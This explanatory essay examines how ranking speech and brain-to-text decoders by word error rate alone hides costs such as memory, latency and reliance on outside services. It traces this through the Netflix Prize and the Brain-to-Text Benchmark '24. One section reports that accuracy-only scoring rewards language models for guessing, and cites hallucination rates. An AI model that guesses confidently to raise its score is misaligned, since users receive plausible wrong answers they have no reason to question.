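# The hidden costs of benchmark-driven progress in speech recognition and neural decoding

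## What does a leaderboard score record, and what does it leave out?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Captioning services, dictation programs and voice assistants depend on it. A speech brain-computer interface, also called a speech neuroprosthesis, produces text from brain activity instead. Surgeons implant electrodes in a person who cannot speak intelligibly because of paralysis, and a computer decodes the activity recorded as the person tries to say a sentence. Both fields track progress mainly through benchmarks, which are shared public tests, and usually rank results by a single figure based on the number of word errors. Error rates have fallen a long way, but this figure does not measure how much memory a system uses, how long its user waits for a sentence, or whether it will still work next month.

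### Benchmarks and leaderboards

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a task, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks entries by score. In speech recognition, the task is to transcribe a recording, and the dataset pairs recordings with correct transcripts. Entrants build their systems on the training set, and the score comes from the evaluation set, usually called the test set.

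Organisers often withhold the correct answers to the test set because a test score is a fair estimate of how a system would do on new sentences only if its builders worked independently of the test sentences. A system that had memorised the answers would score perfectly but might be unable to transcribe any other sentence. The estimate also needs enough test sentences, drawn from the same source as the new ones. The Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24, a contest in decoding attempted speech, withholds the transcripts of 1,200 sentences and returns one error rate for the whole set.

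Freiesleben and Zezulka write the score as an average over the test set *D*:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the system, *x* a recording, *y* its correct transcript, and ℓ the function that measures the error. (Speech researchers usually pool the errors over all the words in the test set instead of averaging sentence by sentence, but this doesn't affect the point here.) ℓ depends only on the system's output and the correct transcript. Two systems that produce the same words get the same score, even if one runs on a phone and the other needs a rack of servers.

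The format took hold in American speech research in the 1980s. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM researcher whose group had pioneered this way of working, recounts how Charles Wayne started a speech programme in 1986 at DARPA, the US military's research funding agency. He had all its teams share training material, test material and an automatic metric fixed in advance. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like a return to kindergarten, but it made the field easier to enter and gave funders proof of gradual progress for decades.

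### Word error rate

The usual metric is the word error rate (WER). Scoring software lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the substituted words *S*, the deleted words *D* and the inserted words *I*. It then divides by *N*, the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "could you please bring my glasses from the kitchen table", which is ten words, and the system prints "could you bring my classes from the old kitchen table". The system has deleted "please", substituted "classes" for "glasses" and inserted "old". Three errors in ten words is a WER of 30%. Lower is better, and WER can exceed 100% because inserted words add errors without lengthening the correct transcript.

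All three errors count equally, although "classes" spoils the request and losing "please" hardly matters. The organizers of the early contests knew about this. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, the rules for DARPA's June 1988 tests, Pallett relayed a colleague's observation that a large proportion of good systems' errors came from dropping "the", which mostly left the meaning intact. The rules let entrants count such cases separately, but only in addition to the full total.

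The error rate also depends on which words the test contains. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) imagine a user who may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. One decoder supports only 50 of them but always gets those right, while another supports all 1,000 and gets half of them right. Tested on their own vocabularies, the first decoder is 100% accurate and the second is 50% accurate. But the first conveys only 5% of the words the user wants, while the second conveys 50%. This matters less within a single benchmark, where every entrant is tested on the same sentences, but it makes error rates from different studies risky to compare.

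The phoneme error rate (PER) applies the WER calculation to phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language. English has about forty phonemes. Researchers usually measure PER earlier in the system than WER.

### How a speech decoder produces text

Many speech decoders work in stages, and the stages differ greatly in what they cost to run.

The first component is the encoder, a neural network that turns the incoming signal into probabilities over speech sounds or characters. For audio, the signal typically arrives as a list of numbers for every 10 milliseconds of sound, with each number giving the energy in one frequency band (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

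The transcripts used to train an encoder give the words but not when each sound occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a common way to train without that timing. At each time step, the encoder outputs a probability for every sound and one for a "blank", which stands for no new sound. To turn a sequence of steps into phonemes, the software merges immediate repeats and then removes the blanks, so that G, G, blank, L, A, A, S becomes G, L, A, S, the start of "glasses". A blank between two identical symbols prevents them from being merged, which preserves genuine doubles. During training, CTC adds up the probabilities of all the step-by-step sequences that reduce to the correct phonemes, so nobody has to mark the timing by hand.

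Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each step and collapses the result, and PER is often calculated from this output. The output tends to contain near misses, such as "classes" for "glasses". The two words differ only in their first consonant, and the tongue makes G and K in the same place. CTC treats the output at each step as independent of the other outputs, given the input, so it cannot learn that some sequences of sounds or words are more likely than others. That knowledge has to come from a language model.

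The simplest language model is an n-gram model, a table of how likely each word is after the preceding *n* − 1 words. A 3-gram table covers three words at a time and a 5-gram table covers five. The decoder combines the table with the encoder's probabilities in a beam search. At each step it extends every partial sentence it is holding, scores the extensions, and keeps only the best few. The score of a candidate sentence *w* for the signal *x* has roughly this form:

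$$\log P_{\text{encoder}}(w \mid x) + \lambda \log P_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

The weight λ sets how far the language model can overrule the encoder. A wider beam loses fewer good candidates and takes more computation.

After "bring my", both "glasses" and "classes" are plausible, and the later word "kitchen" shows which is right. No entry in a 3-gram table is long enough to hold "glasses from the kitchen". A 5-gram table can hold that sequence if it occurred in the text used to build the table. Tables of longer sequences need more memory. A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, and although real tables store only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, they grow quickly with *n*.

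Some systems have a last stage called rescoring. A large language model computes the probability of each complete candidate sentence from the beam search, and the decoder re-ranks the candidates by combining these new scores with the old ones. The large language model can use the entire sentence as context, so it has a good chance of scoring "glasses" above the alternatives. However, rescoring can't recover the right sentence if the beam search has already discarded it.

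Brain-to-text systems have the same structure, with neural activity in place of audio. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder whose encoder emits probabilities every 80 milliseconds for each phoneme, a blank, and a marker for the silence between words. A 3-gram language model with a 125,000-word vocabulary turns these probabilities into a sentence. The researchers measured phoneme error rate (PER) on the encoder's output before the language model, and word error rate (WER) on the output of the whole pipeline. Willett, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* that an encoder with fewer phoneme errors does not always lead to fewer word errors.

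A cascade combines a separate encoder with an external language model, while an end-to-end system uses a single trained network to output the text directly. Both produce a string of words, the only output needed to compute WER.

### What the error rate omits

Computation is the amount of arithmetic a system performs, both in training and each time someone uses it. Memory is the space needed to hold the encoder, the n-gram table and any large language model at the same time. A language model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes before it processes a word. Together, computation and memory determine whether a decoder can run on a device beside the user or needs a remote server.

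A system's speed needs more than one measure. Latency is the delay between the user's input and the system's output. Throughput is how much input the system processes in a given period. The usual measure of processing speed is the real-time factor (RTF), the processing time divided by the duration of the input. A system that takes 2 seconds to process a 10-second recording has an RTF of 0.2. Some researchers prefer the inverse, RTFx, which is 5 in this example and higher for faster systems. An RTF below 1, or an RTFx above 1, means that the system keeps pace with the input. Pallett reports that the systems in DARPA's live tests of 1987 took about ten times the length of the utterance, an RTF of about 10.

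A system that transcribes faster than real time can still keep a speaker waiting. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, equate a higher RTFx with lower latency, but they process recordings in batches of up to 64, and a batch can have both a high RTFx and a long wait. If a server takes 8 seconds to transcribe 64 recordings of 10 seconds each, it processes 640 seconds of audio at an RTFx of 80, but every speaker still waits 8 seconds, and that wait matters more than RTFx to someone trying to hold a conversation.

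Causal operation matters for the same reason. A causal, or streaming, model uses only past and present input, so it can put words on the screen while the user is still speaking. A bidirectional model also uses input from later in the sentence, which tends to improve accuracy because later sounds often clarify earlier ones, but it has to wait for that input. On a 10-second sentence, a bidirectional model with an RTF of 0.01 needs only a tenth of a second of processing, but if it uses the whole sentence, it can't start until the 10 seconds are over. This delay doesn't matter to someone transcribing an archive of old interviews.

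Some systems rely on outside models, such as a large language model on another company's servers. The user needs an internet connection, has to send private speech elsewhere, and depends on the provider to keep the model available. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues, 2025) gives connection and privacy as reasons for wanting brain-to-text decoders that run on the user's own device. It also calls for decoders that adapt as conditions change. Signals from implanted electrodes drift over days, which makes a trained decoder less accurate. In the 2023 study by Willett and colleagues, the participant recorded new training sentences at the start of each evaluation day. A single error rate pooled over many days does not show whether a decoder stayed steady or started well and got worse.

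### Comparing systems on several criteria

Once there is more than one criterion, "best" may no longer pick out a single system. Take three invented ones:

| System | WER | RTFx | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20 | 40 GB |
| B | 6% | 200 | 8 GB |
| C | 7% | 100 | 2 GB |

A leaderboard that ranks by WER puts A first and C last. B beats C on both WER and speed, so nobody who cares only about those two has a reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much speed a user would give up to lower WER by one percentage point. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other system is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

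Adding memory to the comparison puts C on the frontier too, because it needs less memory than either of the others. It is also the only one of the three that runs on a device with 4 gigabytes of memory. A frontier reflects only the criteria that were measured, so a system can look pointless because nobody measured what it is good at.

### When a cost is hidden

A hidden cost, here, is one that the metric does not record and that the user bears instead of the entrant. WER does not record the electricity used in training, but this cost is not hidden in that sense, because the entrant pays the bill and has a reason to keep it down. The memory that a finished decoder needs at a patient's bedside can be a hidden cost. It may be almost no burden to the entrant during a contest, when a large shared computer does the work, and then fall on the patient every day afterwards. A company that sells transcription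 from its own servers is an intermediate case, because it pays for the computation itself and so has a motive to economise that a university team entering a contest may lack.

An entrant can publish a cost in full and it will still be hidden in this sense, because publishing it does not change the ranking. The DARPA rules of June 1988 required entrants to report processing times, but the total percent error did not include time, and the organisers had by then dropped the live tests, in which a slow system kept a speaker waiting. A decade later, the contest described in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) had a separate category for systems that ran in under ten times real time, which made speed a condition of the ranking.

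Whether the hidden costs are large is an empirical question. Entrants may keep their systems small even if the metric ignores memory, and a change that improves accuracy can also reduce the resources a decoder needs. The open questions are whether ranking by WER alone leads entrants to build systems that take more resources to use, how much more, and whether those requirements later fall under the same ranking.

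## Why does ranking by accuracy alone reward expensive systems?

An entrant who wants first place on a leaderboard and a person who will use the winning system every day are after different things. Let *E*(*s*) be the error rate of a system *s* in percentage points, and let *c*₁(*s*), *c*₂(*s*) and so on be its costs to the user, such as gigabytes of memory or seconds of delay. The two aims are then:

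$$\text{entrant: minimise } E(s) \qquad\qquad \text{user: minimise } E(s) + \sum_k w_k\, c_k(s)$$

Each weight *w* is the number of points of error that the user would accept to save one unit of the corresponding cost. Ranking by error rate alone is the same as setting every weight in the user's formula to zero.

The three invented systems from the previous section show how much the weights matter. System A had a WER of 5% and needed 40 GB of memory, B had 6% and 8 GB, and C had 7% and 2 GB. If memory is the only cost that counts, the totals come out like this, and the lowest total in each row wins:

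| Points of error per GB | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the leaderboard) | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Each row has a different winner. The formula also applies to adding a component. Suppose a second language model would cut WER by 0.2 points and take up another 10 GB. An entrant ranked by accuracy alone would add it, because any reduction in WER helps. For a user with a weight of 0.1 points per GB, those 10 GB are as bad as a full point of error, so the new system is 0.8 points worse. Any addition makes the system worse for a user if it lowers WER by less than the user's weight times the gigabytes it adds.

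This way of putting the problem comes from Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), a critique of leaderboards for language-processing software. They treat a leaderboard as a consumer, which they admit is unorthodox, so that they can compare its preferences with those of the people who use the models. They also note that the reward depends on rank. Suppose a simple model scores 78% on a task, a better one 81%, and the leader, which is very large, 92%. A light model that scored 85% might suit many users, but it would not top the leaderboard. Their example is SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most of the submitted models were large and more than 85% accurate. That fits their argument but is weak evidence for it, since researchers in those years had many other reasons to build large models. The SNLI leaderboard listed each model's size,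 but size did not affect the ranking.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that people build more efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. Its builders had a reason to economise because efficiency is useful in practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim only that the leaderboard adds nothing to that reason. Entrants also have limited budgets, so their model of leaderboards predicts waste mainly in costs that entrants don't bear.

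### Diminishing returns

Nothing so far gives entrants a taste for expense. A free improvement moves an entry up the ranking just as well as a costly one, and a sensible entrant takes the free ones first. The trouble is that they run out. In deep learning, the computation *C* needed to reach an error rate *E* has often followed something close to a power law:

$$C = k \left(\frac{1}{E}\right)^{\alpha}$$

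Halving the error rate multiplies the computation required by 2^α, or 512 when α = 9, whatever the starting error rate. Each one-point reduction counts the same on the leaderboard but takes more computation as the error rate falls: going from 10% to 9% takes 2.6 times the computation, going from 6% to 5% takes 5.2 times, and going from 3% to 2% takes 38 times.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated the exponent of 9 for ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They gathered 1,058 research papers, along with other benchmark sources, and plotted error rate against computation on logarithmic scales. The slope was −0.11, or about −1/9. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error could have required between 128 and about 15,000 times as much computation.

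They compare this with a lower bound from statistical theory. Estimation error shrinks at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. Deep learning tends to use networks with more parameters than training examples, and to keep that true, the network must also grow fourfold. Training computation scales with the product of the two, so it grows by a factor of 16, or 2⁴. The ImageNet exponent of 9, though, is for the computation in a single pass through the network, which is repeated every time someone runs the model. A single pass depends on the size of the network and not on the amount of data, so on the same assumptions it should need only four times as much computation, an exponent of 2. The gap between theory and practice therefore looks even wider for running a model than the comparison of 9 with 4 suggests.

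Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance, so much of it came from other factors. The dependence on computation did not weaken when Thompson and colleagues allowed for general progress over time, but three years of better algorithms had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power. The team also made a rougher estimate from the hardware and time used to train each model. The exponent was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for a question-answering test, and around 50 for object detection, for picking out names in text and for translation. An exponent of 50 would mean that halving the error takes a quadrillion times the computation, so it is probably better read as a sign that extra hardware improved results very little on those tests. All the estimates describe models from 2020 or earlier, and the exponent for a current speech recogniser may be quite different.

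Thompson and colleagues tried to include speech recognition, using a test built from telephone conversations, but had to drop it because too few papers reported how much computation they used. Many papers in other fields gave no computational details. Researchers may leave these details out because accuracy rankings don't reward reporting them, or simply out of habit. By then, a campaign called "Green AI" was pressing researchers to take energy and computation seriously, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought a shortage of small, efficient models was holding the campaign back.

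### Why ensembles win, and what they cost

One dependable way to lower the error rate by using more computation is to run several models and combine their outputs. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose three decoders each get 10% of words wrong, and we take the version of each word that at least two of them agree on. If their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong on only 2.8% of words. Real decoders share some mistakes because some words are hard for all of them. The last column of this table assumes that every decoder fails on the same 5% of words and makes its remaining errors independently.

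| Decoders | Running cost | Errors if independent | Errors if half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

Every member of an ensemble has to process every sentence, so computation grows in proportion to the number of members, as does memory if they all stay loaded. Running them in parallel on separate hardware avoids most of the extra delay, but requires having that hardware. In the last column, going from three decoders to five adds two thirds more computation and removes less than one point of error. That reduction can still decide first place on a close leaderboard, and strong entries in brain-to-text contests have used ensembles too.

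For predictions that are numbers, there is a neat formula. If *M* equally good models each have a mean squared error of σ², and any two have errors with correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

The first term stays the same however many models the entrant adds. The second term halves when *M* goes from one to two, so the second model provides half the improvement that averaging can ever give. Getting the other half would take an unlimited number of further models, each of which takes as much compute to run as the second.

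### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) gives the company's account of what followed.

After a year, a team won the first progress prize with an 8.43% improvement, having spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix looked at the two best. One, matrix factorization, describes each film and member by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. Its RMSE was 0.8914. The other, a neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, had an RMSE of 0.8990. A weighted sum of the two reduced the RMSE to 0.88. If the blend gave them roughly equal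 weight, the correlation between their errors was about 0.93, by the formula above. Blending helped even though the two algorithms were wrong about mostly the same ratings.

Teams in the Netflix Prize moved up the rankings by merging. Bell (2009), a member of one of the leading teams, describes in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* how the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and jumped to second. The two other serious rivals then joined forces and drew level with Bell's team. Researchers also studied how best to combine predictions. Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein, in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System*, found that a simple weighted sum did not give the lowest error on the Netflix data, so a team seeking a small further gain in accuracy had reason to make the combining stage more elaborate as well.

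The entry that won the $1 million two years after the first progress prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to deploy them. Netflix did deploy the two algorithms from the first year, although people often tell the story as if the contest had produced nothing usable. It first had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million, and to take in new ratings as members added them. Amatriain reports that both were still in the recommendation engine in 2013.

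Cost was only one reason Netflix left out the rest of the models. By the time the contest ended, it was moving on from predicting ratings to other ways of personalising its service. Still, the case is about as close as one gets to seeing how a user weighs accuracy against cost. Netflix paid for the engineers' time and for running the system, and it stopped adding models long before the contestants did.

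### Guessing

Besides favoring systems that use more memory, accuracy scoring encourages guessing, which gives users more wrong answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than declining to answer whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above one half.

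Under word error rate (WER), a decoder that knows a word was there can't hurt its score by guessing the word instead of leaving it out. An omission counts as one deletion and a wrong guess as one substitution, which add equally to the score, while a correct guess counts as no error. But someone who speaks through the decoder may well prefer a gap to a plausible wrong word that the listener has no reason to question.

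The best measurements of guessing come from large language models answering factual questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports accuracy and two other figures. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined or answered only in part. The net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100.

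At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the hallucination rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. These differences are big enough to change how the models rank. Early in November, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 68% of questions right, ten points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, but Carbon led on the net score by 54 to 46. Those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions for Fable and about 4 or 5 for Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right but tied with Fable on the net score.

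In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's researchers blamed the tests. They reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A company article of the same name compares two OpenAI models. The older one, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, against 26% for the newer one. A developer has an interest in blaming the scoring, but these figures support OpenAI's argument, because ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

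A model does not necessarily have to guess to be accurate. Per hundred questions, Carbon got ten more right than Argon and only two or three more wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was still the second lowest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested.

### The case for one number

There is still a good case for ranking by a single metric. With several criteria, most entrants can find one on which they look best. The builder of system C would point to memory and the builder of B to speed, and both would be right. Fixing one metric in advance prevents entrants from choosing their own after seeing the results. Amatriain credits the Netflix Prize with a "crisp problem definition" that let thousands of teams work on the same problem, but admits that it simplified the real one. The DARPA speech programmes had relied on the same approach two decades earlier.

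Error rates are also easier to measure than computing requirements. Anyone with the transcripts can score a system's output in seconds and get the same result on any computer, so researchers can quickly test a change and discard it if it doesn't help. Thompson and colleagues warn that their hardware-based measure is less precise because it depends on how efficiently each system uses its hardware, and the real-time factor changes with the machine and the batch size.

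A hospital, a phone maker and a broadcaster would also choose different weights, so any formula the organisers picked would be open to dispute. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that no ranking can satisfy every user, and they would rather have leaderboards publish the costs and let users do their own weighting. Every user does, however, want more accuracy, other things being equal.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that accuracy contests are a waste of effort, or that the organisers have overlooked an obviously better formula. It is a much weaker answer to the argument that these contests encourage expensive systems, because ranking by accuracy alone gives cost a weight of zero, which hardly any user would choose. A single score is also easier to dispute than it looks, because entrants who submit repeatedly can tune their systems to a hidden test set. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point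 to proposals by Hardt and Blum for preventing this, but add that other researchers think the worry is overblown.

The defence works best where someone simplifies the winning entry afterwards. Netflix could do that because it ran the contest, had the source code, employed engineers who could extract two of the 107 algorithms, and knew what a better prediction was worth to it. A paralysed person who receives a contest-winning decoder can't take it apart to find out which parts are worth keeping.

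## How did entrants to the Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24 cut the error rate, and at what cost?

The Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24 makes it unusually easy to see what it took to gain a few points of accuracy, because the leading teams described their systems and several gave the error rate of a single decoder before they combined it with others. Four teams had beaten the organisers' baseline by the deadline of 1 June 2024, and the winners had cut the word error rate (WER) from 9.76% to 5.77%. More than half of that gain came from running ten decoders instead of one and having GPT-3.5, a large language model from OpenAI, merge their sentences.

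### The benchmark and its baseline

All the recordings come from one person, known as T12, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. On each trial, T12 saw a sentence on a screen, waited for a cue and tried to say it. Feghhi and colleagues count 10,850 sentences from 24 days over almost four months: 8,770 for training, 880 for checking a system during development, and 1,200 for the hidden test. They describe signals from 128 electrodes in the ventral premotor cortex, a brain area involved in producing speech movements. Each electrode provides two measurements every 20 milliseconds: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which is a sign that nearby neurons were firing, and the power of the signal in the frequency range of that firing.

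The benchmark ranked entries by WER alone, and the organisers supplied a working decoder to start from. Its encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes the recording step by step and keeps a running summary. Each step takes in 640 milliseconds of activity and starts 80 milliseconds after the previous one, so consecutive inputs overlap by 87.5%. A pruned 5-gram table guides the beam search, and the full 5-gram table rescores the results. Finally, OPT 6.7B, an openly available language model with 6.7 billion parameters, rescores the best 100 sentences.

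*LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this decoder's peak memory at 322.9 GB, plus 9 GB on the graphics card. That is about twenty times the memory of a 16 GB laptop, and the encoder accounts for very little of it. Before decoding starts, the software compiles the pronunciation dictionary and the 5-gram table into one graph of possible word sequences. This keeps the search fast, but the graph has to stay in memory. The 5-gram table summarises 99 billion words of web text, according to *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025). A 3-gram table needs only about 60 GB, according to an estimate provided with the code for *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024).

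The largest memory requirement therefore predated the first entries, and entrants had no competitive reason to remove it. Replacing the 5-gram table with the 3-gram would have saved some 240 GB, but it would not have improved an entrant's ranking and would probably have reduced accuracy. The leading published systems all kept the large decoder until LightBeam replaced it in 2026.

### The four entries that beat it

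| Place | Entry | One decoder alone | Decoders run | Model that combines them | Final WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Baseline | 9.76% | 1 | none | 9.76% |
| 4 | Linderman Lab | 9.22% | 1 | none | 9.22% |
| 3 | LISA | about 9.7% | 10 | fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 8.9% |
| 2 | TeamCyber | 8.89% | 2 | Llama 2 7B | 8.26% |
| 1 | DCoND-LIFT | 8.09% | 10 | fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 5.77% |

The Linderman Lab, a Stanford group, first replaced the GRU with Mamba, a newer kind of network meant for long sequences. Mamba matched the baseline's phoneme error rate (PER), but the full pipeline got 11.05% of words wrong, so the lab went back to the GRU and looked for better ways to train it. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a tenth of its value three quarters of the way through training. They also hid random parts of the input to stop the network memorising its training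 data, and penalised it for outputting too many blanks. With these changes, the pipeline got 9.22% of words wrong.

A gain of half a point could be luck, because the same network trained from a different random starting point gives a slightly different score. When Feghhi and colleagues retrained the baseline ten times for the LightBeam work, it averaged 9.71%, and their standard error implies that individual runs typically varied by about 0.25 points. The lab's entry beat the average by nearly twice that amount, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The lab's follow-up tests, with three runs for each change, suggest that the gain came mainly from the learning rate. After the deadline, the lab added a few layers to the network, including one that keeps its internal values in a steady range, and trained for twice as long. These changes lowered the WER to 8.00% with a single decoder,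 which was better than two of the three entries that had finished above the lab's.

Speech researchers designed the penalty on blanks to make a recogniser output its symbols sooner, which a WER ranking does not measure. The penalty did not lower the error rate here, and the lab left checking whether it changed the timing to future work.

LISA, by the Stanford doctoral student Tyler Benster, was the first entry to beat the baseline and introduced the idea that shaped the contest. Benster trained the baseline repeatedly from different random starting points and gave the resulting sentences to a large language model, which had to produce the best transcript from them. At first this was unreliable. The model added preambles or made up words, and sometimes the result was worse than the baseline. Asking it to choose the most accurate transcript helped. On sentences with known answers, single decoders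 had a WER of about 14.6%, and merging ten of them without any further training of the language model gave 13.7%. Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of the task, removed more of the stray text, and LISA scored 8.9% on the hidden test. (The hidden sentences were easier to decode, so the drop from 13.7% to 8.9% does not measure the benefit of fine-tuning.)

LISA placed above the Linderman Lab on the leaderboard by about 0.3 points, but it did ten times as much decoding and depended on GPT-3.5. Few users would probably accept both for such a small improvement.

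TeamCyber, a group from research institutes in Beijing, also tried to improve the encoder's design first. Some of their variants reached a PER of about 15% but still produced more word errors than the baseline. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, worked better and gave them two decoders with WERs of 8.89% and 9.16%. Each decoder produced one sentence through the usual 5-gram and OPT stages, and the system kept whichever sentence Llama 2 7B, another open language model, scored higher. This lowered the WER to 8.26%, 0.63 points below that of the better decoder alone, but it doubled the decoding work and added a model that takes up 14 GB.

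Willett and colleagues report that LISA's idea "quickly inspired other entries", and all of the top three used some version of it. A public ranking helps effective techniques spread, including those that multiply the computation required.

### How the winning decoder works

The first half of DCoND-LIFT, from a team at the University of Washington, deals with the overlap between speech sounds and doesn't involve ensembles. The mouth starts moving towards the next sound before it finishes the current one, so the brain activity for a D after one vowel differs from the activity for a D after another. An encoder that has to learn a single pattern for D therefore lumps several different patterns together.

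In *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) had their encoder predict diphones instead. A diphone is a sound paired with the one before it. With 40 classes, counting silence, there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. The word "hope" has three phonemes, H, OW and P, but seven diphones: silence to H, H to H, H to OW, OW to OW, OW to P, P to P, and P to silence. Pairs such as H to H represent a sound continuing.

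The language model still needs phonemes, so the decoder adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that end in the same sound:

$$P(c \mid X) = \sum_{b} P(b \to c \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the neural activity, *c* the current sound and *b* the sound before it. Suppose a person is trying to say "my glasses", and at the start of the second word the encoder gives these invented probabilities:

| Current sound | After silence | After the vowel of "my" | Total |
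|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The most probable single pair ends in K, which would lead towards "classes". But pairs ending in G have a higher total probability, because the encoder gave G a fairly high probability and split it between pairs with and without a pause before the sound.

During training, Li and colleagues scored the network on both tasks, with a loss of this form:

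$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{phoneme}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{diphone}}$$

The weight α started small and grew, so training emphasized phoneme pairs early on and single phonemes later. The phoneme error rate fell from 16.62% with ordinary phonemes to 15.34%. Running the network takes little extra computation. Its last layer has 1,600 outputs instead of 40, but summing reduces them to 40 before the beam search, so the search is no larger than before.

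### What the other nine decoders added

The team then trained ten of these decoders and ran each one's output through the 5-gram and OPT stages. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 received the ten resulting sentences and the phoneme sequences behind them, and wrote the final version. LISA had passed on only the sentences. With the phonemes, GPT-3.5 could detect when a decoder had output the right phonemes but the n-gram search had converted them into the wrong words.

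One DCoND decoder by itself had a WER of about 8.09% in the organisers' report, and Li and colleagues give 8.06%. Taking the organisers' figure, the total gain of 3.99 points splits like this:

| Step | WER before | WER after | Points gained | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single decoder | 9.76% | 8.09% | 1.67 | 42% |
| Ten decoders merged by GPT-3.5 | 8.09% | 5.77% | 2.32 | 58% |

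The extra resources needed at run time are split far less evenly. The better decoder needs almost none. Merging needs ten passes through an encoder, ten beam searches, and a request to OpenAI's servers, and OPT has to score up to 1,000 candidate sentences instead of up to 100. The ten searches can take turns using the same 5-gram graph, which adds little memory but makes the user wait longer. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds per sentence for a similar single pipeline, so ten in a row would take about 2.4 seconds before GPT-3.5 starts. Running the searches on ten separate machines would avoid most of that wait, but each machine would need about 320 GB of memory.

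The 58% also includes the effect of fine-tuning. When the team instead gave GPT-3.5 worked examples with each request, the error rate was 7.29%, so fine-tuning was responsible for 1.52 of the 2.32 points. Fine-tuning happens once, before anyone uses the system, and doesn't add any decoders. The figures above don't rule out that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 given the output of only one decoder could have fixed some of the same mistakes with a tenth of the decoding work.

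Cutting the error rate from 8.09% to 5.77% means a user sees about one wrong word in seventeen instead of one in twelve. Someone with a powerful computer in the next room might well accept ten times the computation for that. But as long as the merging depends on GPT-3.5, they also have to send everything they say to an outside company, however powerful their own hardware is.

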